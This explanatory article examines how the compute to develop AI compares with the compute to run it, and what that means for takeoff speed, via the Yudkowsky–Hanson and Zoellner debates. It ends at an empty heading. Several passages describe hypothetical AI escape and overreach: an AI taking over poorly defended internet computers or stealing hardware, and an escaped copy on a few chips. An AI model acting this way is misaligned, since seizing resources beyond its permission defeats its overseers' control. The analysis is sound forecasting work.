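# The compute needed to develop AI compared with the compute needed to run it, and what the ratio implies for takeoff speed

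## What counts as the compute to develop an AI, and what counts as the compute to run it?

Developing an AI system takes far more compute than using it once. A company may keep tens of thousands of specialised chips busy for months to produce a model that then answers a question in seconds. Some writers infer from this gap that an AI on modest hardware could not quickly build a better successor, because the first one took so much compute to develop. Others draw the opposite conclusion, because the chips that built one AI can run a great many copies of it, and those copies could do research. The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on what a writer counts as development and as running, and over what period.

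### Basic terms

*Compute* is the amount of calculation a task takes, or the hardware that supplies it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people also use the word for the speed at which a processor calculates. The usual unit for an amount of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second.

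Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that set those strengths, plus a few other adjustable values. A large model has many billions of them. Language models handle text in *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide written for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may be split into "un", "believe" and "able".

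*Training* is the process that sets a model's parameters. A language model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction, repeating this across trillions of tokens. Developers first train the model on a huge, general collection of text (pre-training), then refine it on narrower data or by rewarding good answers (post-training). *Inference* is the use of the model after training, and the compute it takes is the model's *running compute*. The compute needed to answer a question varies. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a hard question can take many times the tokens and compute of an easy one.

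*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers define the start and end points differently. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) starts much earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends at 100%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a definition from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice of start and end points greatly affects the estimate. Davidson's best guess was about three years from 20% to 100%, but less than a year from AI that matches human professionals to superintelligence.

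Davidson also says that AI "could readily automate" a job only when it is good enough to do the work and its owner has enough compute to run the copies needed to replace everybody who does that job. An AI may meet the first condition but not the second, which is one reason running compute matters to takeoff.

### What goes into development

*Development compute* is all the calculation used to produce a model: thinking, experiments, generating training data, and the final training run.

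Developing an AI involves deciding what to try, writing the code and interpreting the results. Companies don't count this work in their compute budgets when people do it, but it uses compute when an AI does it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, therefore budgets an imagined leading company's compute for running AI researchers separately from the compute for their experiments. Development and running compute overlap here, because the compute that runs a model doing AI research also helps develop its successor.

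*Experiment compute* is the part of development compute used to test ideas rather than to train the released model. Companies try methods at various scales before committing to a large training run, and they train some models they never release. Failed experiments count too, because they use compute just as successful ones do.

Training data increasingly comes from other models. The developer has a model write many answers, keeps the good ones and trains on those, which are called *synthetic data*. Dean guessed that OpenAI kept roughly one token in sixteen when it used GPT-4o this way in 2024. Generating the answers is again inference, but it counts as part of development.

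The *final training run* is the run that directly produces the released model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, excludes the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that when people quote the cost of training a leading model, they often mean this run alone. Counting only the final run can change which of two models appears to have taken more compute to develop. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

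Dollars are only a rough guide to FLOP, though. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore tends to buy fewer operations, so experiments look larger relative to the final run when both are measured in dollars rather than FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, found no scientific consensus on which calculations count towards that total. They proposed including whatever directly updates the final model's parameters, plus any work that depends on the model's current state, such as games the model plays against itself to generate a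 training signal.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act tell developers to count the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. But developers can leave out exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation, because that compute helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". This exclusion is reasonable for estimating how capable a particular model will be, but bad for questions about self-improvement, because an AI that builds its own successor needs those lessons too. Where nobody has learnt them yet, the compute needed to develop the successor includes the experiments needed to learn them.

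### A total and a rate

Development compute is the total number of FLOP that went into a model, fixed once the model is finished, while running compute is a rate that rises with the number of copies and continues for as long as anyone uses the model. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the terms "stock" and "flow" for the same distinction.

The compute to develop a model is a total, and the compute to run it is a rate, so dividing the first by the second gives a length of time. The claim that a model "took a million times more compute to develop than to run" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says how long the model runs and in how many copies.

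The European Commission's guidelines contain a formula for turning a rate into a total:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L their running time in seconds, H each chip's top speed in FLOP/s, and U the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. One of the Commission's worked examples is a small language model with about a billion parameters, whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At half of top speed, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 42 years on one H100 or about six weeks on 370.

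The same total is small compared with the compute used to run many copies. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models, reported traffic of about two trillion tokens a day. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that this traffic takes roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, on the deliberately high assumption that the models use 100 billion parameters for each token. On that estimate, serving OpenRouter's users for two days takes more compute than the small model's entire training.

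Even the number of copies is not enough by itself, because a *copy*, meaning one running instance of a model, can work quickly or slowly. Dean worked through the trade-off for a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 chips of a kind that might exist in 2027. With as many copies as memory allows, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. When set up for speed, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The fast copies are 30 times quicker, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. The exact figures matter little, since they are forecasts for imagined hardware, but on real hardware too, a claim like "this data centre could run 440,000 AI researchers" is indefinite unless it includes a speed.

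### Four comparisons

The gap between the compute needed to develop an AI and to run it can refer to any of four comparisons, and writers do not always say which they mean.

One option is to compare all the compute used to develop a model, including failures, with the compute needed to run one copy for a year, which represents the work of a single AI employee. This comparison usually gives the largest ratio.

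One way to calculate the ratio is to compare total development compute with the compute used to run all copies of a model. This ratio is usually much smaller than the ratio for a single copy, because a popular model runs in many copies at once. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, a ratio of less than three to one. The true ratio was probably lower, since the inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

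A writer may compare the compute used in the final training run with the compute used to run the trained AI. This leaves out the compute used to find the training method and counts only the compute used to apply it, which is the figure needed to work out how many copies the training hardware could run afterwards. The writer still has to say whether the compute to run the AI is for one copy or all of them.

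Or they may compare the hardware an AI has with the *next-improvement compute*, which is the compute needed to find the next better algorithm and put it to use, starting from existing knowledge. Of the four comparisons, this bears most directly on self-improvement, because an AI trying to improve itself already has the finished model, the code and the record of what failed, so it doesn't have to repeat its own development.

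An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A chip-year is the calculation one chip does in a year. A company used 100,000 chip-years to develop a model, including 10,000 for the final training run. One copy of the model runs on one chip and works at about the speed of a human researcher. The company runs a copy on each of its 50,000 chips. The next improvement is modest and would take 500 chip-years to find and install.

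| Comparison | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total development against one copy for a year | 100,000 ÷ 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| Total development against all copies for a year | 100,000 ÷ 50,000 | 2 to 1 |
| Final training run against all copies for a year | 10,000 ÷ 50,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Next-improvement cost against all the company's chips | 500 chip-years ÷ 50,000 chips | about 4 days |

The ratios 100,000 to 1 and 1 to 5 describe the same company, but the first makes self-improvement sound hopeless and the second makes it sound easy. Neither ratio shows that the improvement would take four days. That time also depends on how many chips the AI has. A copy that had escaped to a machine with ten chips would need 50 years for the same improvement.

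The four days also depend entirely on the figure of 500 chip-years. If the easy ideas had run out, and the next improvement took a long series of large experiments and a new training run, it might need 200,000 chip-years in all. The company's 50,000 chips would then take four years, while the other three rows of the table would stay the same. The next improvement can therefore need more or less compute than the past total. Denain and Wu note that if most of a company's spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. This is good evidence that existing knowledge saves compute, but weaker evidence about how much compute a new improvement needs, because a competitor who is catching up knows that a solution exists, and an AI at the frontier does not.

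Two assumptions make the invented company faster than a real one would be. First, it uses every chip for the improvement, whereas a real company also needs chips to serve customers and do safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats these as competing uses of the same compute. Second, the example assumes that 50,000 chips finish a job 50,000 times as fast as one chip. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so dividing the compute needed for the next improvement by the available hardware gives only the shortest time the improvement could take.

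## How does a high development cost become an argument against a fast takeoff?

The argument from development cost is a reply to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that machines able to design better machines would soon leave people far behind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

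Writers now often discuss a version of this loop that runs through software alone. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Forethought calls it a "software feedback loop", in which AI improves the algorithms, data and post-training methods used to build the next AI. The central example is a leading company where AI has taken over all research and engineering.

The loop itself does not determine how much compute a round of improvement takes or how long the round lasts. Most of the later disagreement is about those two quantities.

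### Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared Good's loop to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. For AI, k stands for the return on self-improvement, which is how much further improvement the AI gets by putting an improvement to work on itself.

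The delay between rounds matters as well as k. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that come out late. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could also have short delays between rounds, because it could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more hardware, without waiting for anybody to build a chip factory.

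He also described the opposite case, a "fizzle". If w units of work on self-improvement return only log(w) units of ability, a million units return about 14, using natural logarithms. Reinvesting those 14 raises the return by roughly 0.00001, so self-improvement is possible but hardly worthwhile.

Yudkowsky expected high returns, and his 2008 essay *Hard takeoff* gives several reasons. One is that hardware was far ahead of the theory of AI. A processor of the time took two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so he suspected that a midsize cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person. On this view, the missing resource is the right algorithm. In his most local version of takeoff, one project finds a basic improvement that it hasn't shared, and its AI pulls so far ahead that a seven-day lead becomes decisive.

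Compute still matters in Yudkowsky's account. In one of his examples, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It speeds up by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky allowed that 10,000 times as much compute might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself, which would cut the fifty years to five. He expected the gain to compound, because every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. But this AI starts with a good enough algorithm and lacks only hardware.

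The economist Robin Hanson disputed the importance of a single missing algorithm in an exchange with Yudkowsky, republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to getting ahead of everyone else. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI also needs that many insights, developing it should take a lot of compute, since somebody has to find them all.

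### Zoellner's argument

In "AI Boxing for Hardware-bound agents", a 2020 LessWrong forum post, Logan Zoellner used the high cost of developing AI as an explicit argument against a fast takeoff. Zoellner contrasted two scenarios. In "Foom", the scarce resource is the correct algorithm, and a lone programmer who finds it sets off a burst of self-improvement that lasts minutes. In "Moof", the scarce resources are compute and training data. A company like Google spends years training the first human-level AI, which starts out about as intelligent as a young child, and within a few more years anyone can use such an AI from a phone.

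The argument for Moof comes to this:

1. Building the first human-level AI takes far more compute and training data than running it.
2. It also takes far more than that AI will have for its own use.
3. People will have found most of the easy improvements by then, so further ones will take more than human ability.
4. To build something better, the AI therefore has to outdo a huge past effort, which Zoellner put at more than 200 years of human work on machines that think.
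5. So the first human-level AI cannot improve itself quickly, and takeoff lasts years, not days.

Zoellner's claim about pace is that progress after the first human-level AI arrives depends on hardware and a lot of further work. Zoellner did not think self-improvement would stop, or that human-level AI would change little.

Zoellner proposed a bet, at odds of at least 20 to 1 against Foom. One possible test is whether the hardware that trains the first human-level AI costs more than $1 million, adjusted for inflation. Zoellner would almost certainly win on those terms, because OpenAI already spends billions of dollars a year on development compute. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that AI capabilities scaled up greatly without self-improvement, which he had not expected.

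But the bet is a poor test of takeoff speed, because it depends only on the first premise. Zoellner would win even if an AI trained on a billion dollars' worth of chips then redesigned itself in a week on the same chips.

### Will everybody know the algorithm in advance?

Zoellner conceded that in 2020 nobody knew which algorithm would produce human-level AI, and called this the strongest argument for Foom. A surprise breakthrough might still lead to rapid progress, but Zoellner gave two reasons to doubt it.

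The first is that different people often make the same important invention independently. Writing arose separately in China, the Middle East and the Americas, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and half a dozen people are claimed to have flown before the Wright brothers. Zoellner inferred that inventions come when conditions are right, rather than when a lone genius appears, and thought the relevant condition for AI was enough hardware.

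One commenter on the post replied that the condition could just as well be earlier ideas. Even with powerful computers, the ancient Greeks would still have had to invent probability, then the theory of rational choice that builds on it, and many other ideas, with different people contributing different ones. This is a good reply, since neither writing nor calculus depended on better hardware. Repeated invention is decent evidence against the scenario of a lone programmer with a secret, but weak evidence about compute.

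Zoellner's other reason is that mice, dogs, chimpanzees and humans seem to share one basic brain design and differ mainly in scale and function. If AI follows the same path, dog-level AI will come first and make money. Long before AI reaches human level, companies will then have spent billions refining it and found any trick that makes it even twice as powerful.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same anatomy. Chimpanzees and humans share most of their neural architecture, so a developer who can build the equivalent of a chimpanzee brain has done nearly all the work, and the rest should go quickly. Even if scale made the whole difference, the human brain is only three times as large as that of a typical primate of our build, according to *Hard takeoff*. Natural selection took millions of years to produce that increase, but a company can triple an AI's hardware by reassigning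 chips. The last step could therefore be fast even if everyone already knows the algorithm.

### Do the easy gains run out at human level?

The third premise holds only if easy improvements happen to run out at about the point where AI matches people. *Hard takeoff* had already asked why they should run out there rather than far beyond it. A commenter on Zoellner's post pointed to chess, where easy improvements did not run out near the human level.

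IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2006, the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, compared with 2851 for Kasparov, the top-rated human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Programs kept improving. The forum thread *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025) discusses a contest on identical 2020 hardware in which Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having a thousand times as much time.

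In that contest, fifteen years of software improvements outweighed a thousandfold advantage in compute. But the improvements did take fifteen years, and the result doesn't show how much compute was used to find them. Chess is good evidence that large improvements can still be found beyond human level, but not that they can be found quickly or with little compute.

AI research is also still producing gains. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest estimate, it falls ninefold in two years. Research budgets have also grown fast, so these gains may be getting more expensive to find.

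### Sunk cost and the cost of the next improvement

The fourth premise treats past development as work the AI has to repeat, but the compute for that work has already been used, and the results are still available. The commenter compared the AI to a child with internet access, because it can read all about mathematics and computer science, then the latest papers on AI and its own source code. People took a very long time to invent the logic gate, partly because most of them weren't looking for anything like it, but an AI can start with the logic gate and everything developed since.

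An AI inside the company that built it also has the company's records of what failed. A stolen copy may lack them, because researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures.

Still, the compute used for past improvements may be some guide to how much future ones will need. Suppose each improvement takes g times as much compute as the one before, with g above 1. After a long series, the next improvement takes about g − 1 times as much as all the earlier ones together. If the compute needed rises by 10% each time, the next improvement takes about a tenth of the past total. If it doubles each time, the next improvement takes about as much as the past total, and Zoellner's fourth premise is roughly right even though the past compute has already been used.

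*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, by adding up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 GPU running at half its top speed could do in less than a day.

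Those figures leave out unpublished failures, the earlier work each idea built on, and much of the later testing at larger scale, so they may be far below the compute the researchers used. But researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments.

Barnett also found that later innovations took more compute. Excluding the quarter of innovations that needed a negligible amount, compute per innovation rose by a factor of 2.53 a year. At that rate, if the number of innovations per year stays the same, the coming year's will take about one and a half times as much compute as those of all previous years combined. This is the best evidence for Zoellner's side, but the trend shows how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since those with more hardware ran larger experiments.

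### Why a costly AI may also be a fast one

The same commenter argued that costly development makes the finished AI fast. The calculation assumes that the performance a fixed sum can buy doubles every 18 months. Imagine a developer who has always run a program on the best machine available for that sum. Most of the total calculation will be recent, because the older machines were so slow. Measured in years of work by the current machine, it comes to

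∫₀^∞ 2^(−t/1.5) dt = 1.5 / ln 2 ≈ 2.2 years

where t is the number of years before the present. Decades of computing on a fixed budget thus amount to about two years on a current machine. The same figure tells a developer who can buy only one machine when to buy it: about 2.2 years before the deadline. A machine bought earlier is too slow, and one bought later has too little time to run.

Suppose an AI needs 20 subjective years of training, as a human adult might, and a year of learning takes about as much compute as a year of thinking. To finish that training in two years, the machine must run the AI at ten times human speed. If the developers had to train 100 versions in those two years to find one that worked, the machine ran 2,000 subjective years of training, so it can run the finished AI at a thousand times human speed.

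The 18-month doubling is now out of date. Barnett cites an estimate that compute per dollar improves by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Developers' budgets are not fixed either, and growing budgets push the other way:

| Growth in the developer's hardware | Past compute, in years of the current machine | AI's speed after one 20-year training | AI's speed if developers trained 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
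| Doubles every 18 months | 2.2 | 9 times human | 920 times human |
| Grows 1.3-fold a year | 3.8 | 5 times human | 520 times human |
| Doubles every year | 1.4 | 14 times human | 1,400 times human |

In every row, the more compute an AI took to develop, the faster it runs on the hardware that developed it. The owner could also run more copies at a lower speed.

Zoellner liked the calculation but still expected "years" rather than "weeks", arguing that a three-year-old has not had 20 years of training and that even a 20-year-old has spent much of that time asleep or watching television. Zoellner also thought the brain did about a hundred times more computation than the commenter had assumed. The first human-level AI would therefore run at roughly human speed on a machine costing $10 million or more, and would speed up only as hardware improved. Reaching ten times human speed would take five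 years with a doubling every 18 months, or almost nine at 1.3-fold a year.

This answer addresses the 20 years but not the 100 versions. Three years of training instead of 20 would lower the speed in the first row to about 1.4 times human speed, but 100 attempts would raise it back to about 140 times. Failed attempts account for a large part of the compute used in development, so Zoellner can't easily insist that development takes a lot of compute and leave them out. Zoellner also accepted that a first human-level AI running 500 times faster than a person would already amount to Foom.

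The weak point in this argument is the second premise, that the AI has far less hardware than its developers used. That may well be true of a copy that escapes to a few rented machines, but it need not be true of an AI that its developer puts to work on research, because the developer still has the chips it used for training.

### What has to be measured

An AI that thinks quickly may still take a long time to develop its successor, because it also needs compute for experiments and perhaps for a new training run. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on how the compute needed for the next improvement compares with the hardware the AI can use. It also depends on how fast that compute requirement grows from one improvement to the next, and on how much each improvement speeds up the work.

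The invented company with 50,000 chips needs 500 chip-years of work for its next improvement, which therefore takes about four days. Suppose each improvement doubles the amount of research the chips can do, and the work divides perfectly among them. If the work required triples each time, each improvement takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes about 140 days. If the work required rises by only 50% each time, each improvement takes three-quarters as long as the last, and any number of improvements can be finished within about two weeks.

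## How do the costs compare for algebra, operating systems and the human brain?

Zoellner's first premise is that building an AI takes far more compute than running it. If the same is true of most things people invent, a high ratio is weak evidence about AI in particular. This can be checked against older inventions, but people did most of the work on them, so the comparison has to express human work in FLOP.

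### Converting human work into compute

The simplest method multiplies the time people worked by an estimate of the brain's speed:

compute = working seconds × FLOP/s of one brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. He relied mainly on counts of the signals that pass between neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark made a rough version of this estimate, assuming that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and that each connection carries about one signal a second. That makes 10¹⁵ signals a second, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if each signal takes one operation to imitate.

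Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the top speed of one H100 chip, is enough. He found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. As checks, he scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, and calculated the most computation physically possible with the brain's energy supply.

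All these figures are uncertain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

Even a correct figure would be an amount of compute that is enough, and the minimum may be far lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example is an old bridge across the same river. Counting the old bridge's bricks gives a number that is certainly enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

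With a working year of 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds, one person-year is 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Carlsmith's plausible range gives 7.2 × 10¹⁹ to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Algebra

Babylonian scribes were solving problems equivalent to quadratic equations almost 4,000 years ago. Around 820, al-Khwarizmi set out general rules for them in words, and by 1637 Descartes was using symbols much like those in a modern schoolbook. Nobody recorded the hours, so any total is a guess. Suppose that over the 800 years between al-Khwarizmi and Descartes, an average of five people worked on algebra full time. That makes 4,000 person-years:

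4,000 × 7.2 × 10⁶ seconds = 2.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds

2.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A student who takes five minutes to solve a quadratic equation on paper uses

300 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Inventing algebra therefore took about 100 million times as much compute as using it once. Carlsmith's range doesn't affect this ratio, because the brain's speed is a factor in both amounts and cancels out. The ratio would rise to a billion to one if we guessed that fifty mathematicians were involved instead of five.

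Once enough people use the method, using it takes more total compute than developing it did. A million students who each solve a hundred equations together use as much compute as all the mathematicians did.

Students also have to learn algebra before they can use it. If that takes 200 hours, it uses 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is far more than solving one equation but only a 40,000th of the compute needed to invent algebra. This puts numbers on the commenter's reply to Zoellner. Somebody who inherits a method has to learn it, which can take tens of thousands of times less compute than finding it.

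Much of the saving comes from not repeating the attempts that led nowhere. Computer science has better records of these than algebra does. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) describes an MIT study that used 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each family solving one problem. A family had eight algorithms on average, and only a couple of them improved efficiency. The rest weren't all failures, since a slower algorithm may be simpler or use less memory. But all of these were good enough to publish, so the full number of attempts must have been much larger.

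A computer can solve the same quadratic equation with the standard formula in about ten operations, which raises the ratio of compute for inventing algebra to compute for using it from 10⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁴. The student's five minutes count as 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP because the conversion includes everything the brain does in that time, and almost none of it is the arithmetic. The estimate for the mathematicians' work may be just as inflated, so 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a poor guide to what a machine would need to discover algebra.

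### An operating system

For an operating system, we can at least count the lines of code. *More Than a Gigabuck* (Wheeler 2001) counted 30,152,114 lines in Red Hat Linux 7.1, a popular version of the free operating system Linux packaged with its applications. The count excludes comments, blank lines, duplicate files and code generated by other programs.

Wheeler turned lines into labour with COCOMO, a formula fitted to records of past software projects:

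person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The exponent is slightly above 1 because large programs take more work per line than small ones. A program with a million lines comes to about 3,400 person-months, or 280 person-years. Wheeler applied the formula to each component separately and added up the results, which came to 95,469 person-months, or just under 8,000 person-years. In compute, this is

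8,000 × 7.2 × 10⁶ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or roughly 6 × 10²⁵. A computer that does 10¹⁰ operations a second, running all year, does

10¹⁰ operations/second × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds = 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

Developing the system therefore took about 180 million times as much compute as running it on one machine for a year. But a billion machines do 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than five times the development total. A billion machines is realistic, at least for the Linux kernel (the core program that manages the hardware), because Android phones use it too.

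Here the brain's speed appears on only one side, so the uncertainty about it carries straight through to the answer:

| Assumed speed of one brain | Development compute | Machines needed to match it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 180 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 18 billion |

At the top of Carlsmith's range, a billion machines would have to run for 18 years before their use outweighed the programmers' work.

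The labour estimate is uncertain too. McPherson, Proffitt and Hale-Evans (2008) applied Wheeler's tools to Fedora 9, a later and much larger version, in *Estimating the Total Development Cost of a Linux Distribution*, and estimated about 59,000 person-years. At that figure, a billion machines would take about 16 months to catch up. Both versions include far more software than anyone would run at once. Red Hat Linux 7.1, for example, came with two word processors, two spreadsheets and two web servers. For Fedora 9's kernel alone, McPherson and her colleagues used a version of the formula meant for more complex code and estimated about 7,600 person-years, close to Wheeler's total for all of Red Hat Linux 7.1.

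Their method probably underestimates development cost because it starts from the finished code, so it misses code that programmers wrote and later deleted. It also misses rejected solutions, although several groups often work on the same problem and only one gets its version accepted. McPherson and colleagues called the focus on added code the biggest weakness of the approach. Most of the missing work is trial and error that an inventor of something new would also face.

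On the other hand, much of the code that the method counts involved little search for better designs. More than half of the kernel in Red Hat Linux 7.1 consisted of drivers, which let the system work with particular printers, disks and other devices. Writing a driver takes skill and time, largely because the programmer has to deal with the device's peculiarities. COCOMO also counts the work of managing projects and writing user manuals. The 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covers all the work of producing a large, useful collection of software, and nobody knows what share of it went into finding out how to build an operating system.

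We also can't infer the work needed for the next version from the past total. Wheeler's method puts Red Hat Linux 6.2, which came out 13 months before 7.1, at about 4,500 person-years. The difference of roughly 3,500 person-years is less than half the total for 7.1, since most of the old code carried over. Even that difference overstates the work done in those 13 months, because some additions, such as the Mozilla web browser, were mature programs that other people had been developing for years.

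### Why the ratio almost always comes out high

In nearly every case, inventing a method takes more work than using it once. An inventor normally has to try the method at least once to find out whether it works, so the work of invention includes at least one use, plus all the failed attempts.

The conversion greatly widens the gap between development and running compute when people develop something that a computer then runs. One second of a programmer's time counts as 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would take 28 hours on a machine doing 10¹⁰ operations a second. Even a trivial program that took one eight-hour day to write would have to run on that machine for 91 years before running it had used as much compute as writing it.

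The exceptions come from very large computers. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, runs at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If a scientist spends ten minutes writing a simulation that uses all of Fugaku for a day, running it takes nearly 60,000 times as much compute as writing it.

A high ratio is also poor evidence that something is hard to improve. By the figures above, the ratio is about 10⁸ for both a student's use of algebra and a computer's use of Linux. Programmers keep improving Linux, while the quadratic formula has been essentially finished for centuries.

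### Evolution and a human lifetime

A third comparison sets the evolution of the human brain against one person's use of it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated evolution's total in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation. It has three inputs:

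- Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- About 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any one time. Cotra based this on the number of nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms.
- Each of them did about as much computation as a nematode, which she put at 10⁴ FLOP/s.

The product is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The worm estimate is reasonably consistent with the one for the human brain. *C. elegans* has about 7,000 connections between its neurons, so 10⁴ FLOP/s is a little over one FLOP per connection per second, close to the one FLOP that Tegmark assumes for people.

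*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explains that Cotra estimated the computation in a human lifetime by multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Evolution therefore took about 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one person's first 30 years.

Evolution's estimated compute is still larger than that of all human brains combined. About 100 billion people have ever lived. Even if each of them had thought for thirty years, the total would be 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimates for evolution. Today's eight billion people would have to think for about 400 million years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP.

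It isn't clear that a lifetime should count as use, though, because a newborn can't do algebra and much of the computation in the first thirty years goes into learning. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that the lifetime figure assumes intelligence comes mostly from learning, while the evolution figure assumes that most of the work is in producing a brain that can learn. If the thirty years are development and an hour of adult thought is one use, the ratio falls from 10¹⁷ to about 300,000, roughly the number of hours in thirty years.

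Cotra used both totals as possible estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative AI. Epoch AI's summary gives her adjusted median for the lifetime approach as 10²⁸ FLOP, well above the 10²⁴ for the brain itself, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. In her forecast, she gave the lifetime approach a weight of only 5% and the evolution approach 10%.

AI developers haven't had to repeat evolution's computation to get useful results. PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or two and a half human lifetimes of brain computation by Cotra's measure. Later models are far more capable, but their training can't have come near 10⁴¹ FLOP either, because ten million H100s running at top speed would need about 300 billion years to do that much.

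### What evolution's total leaves out

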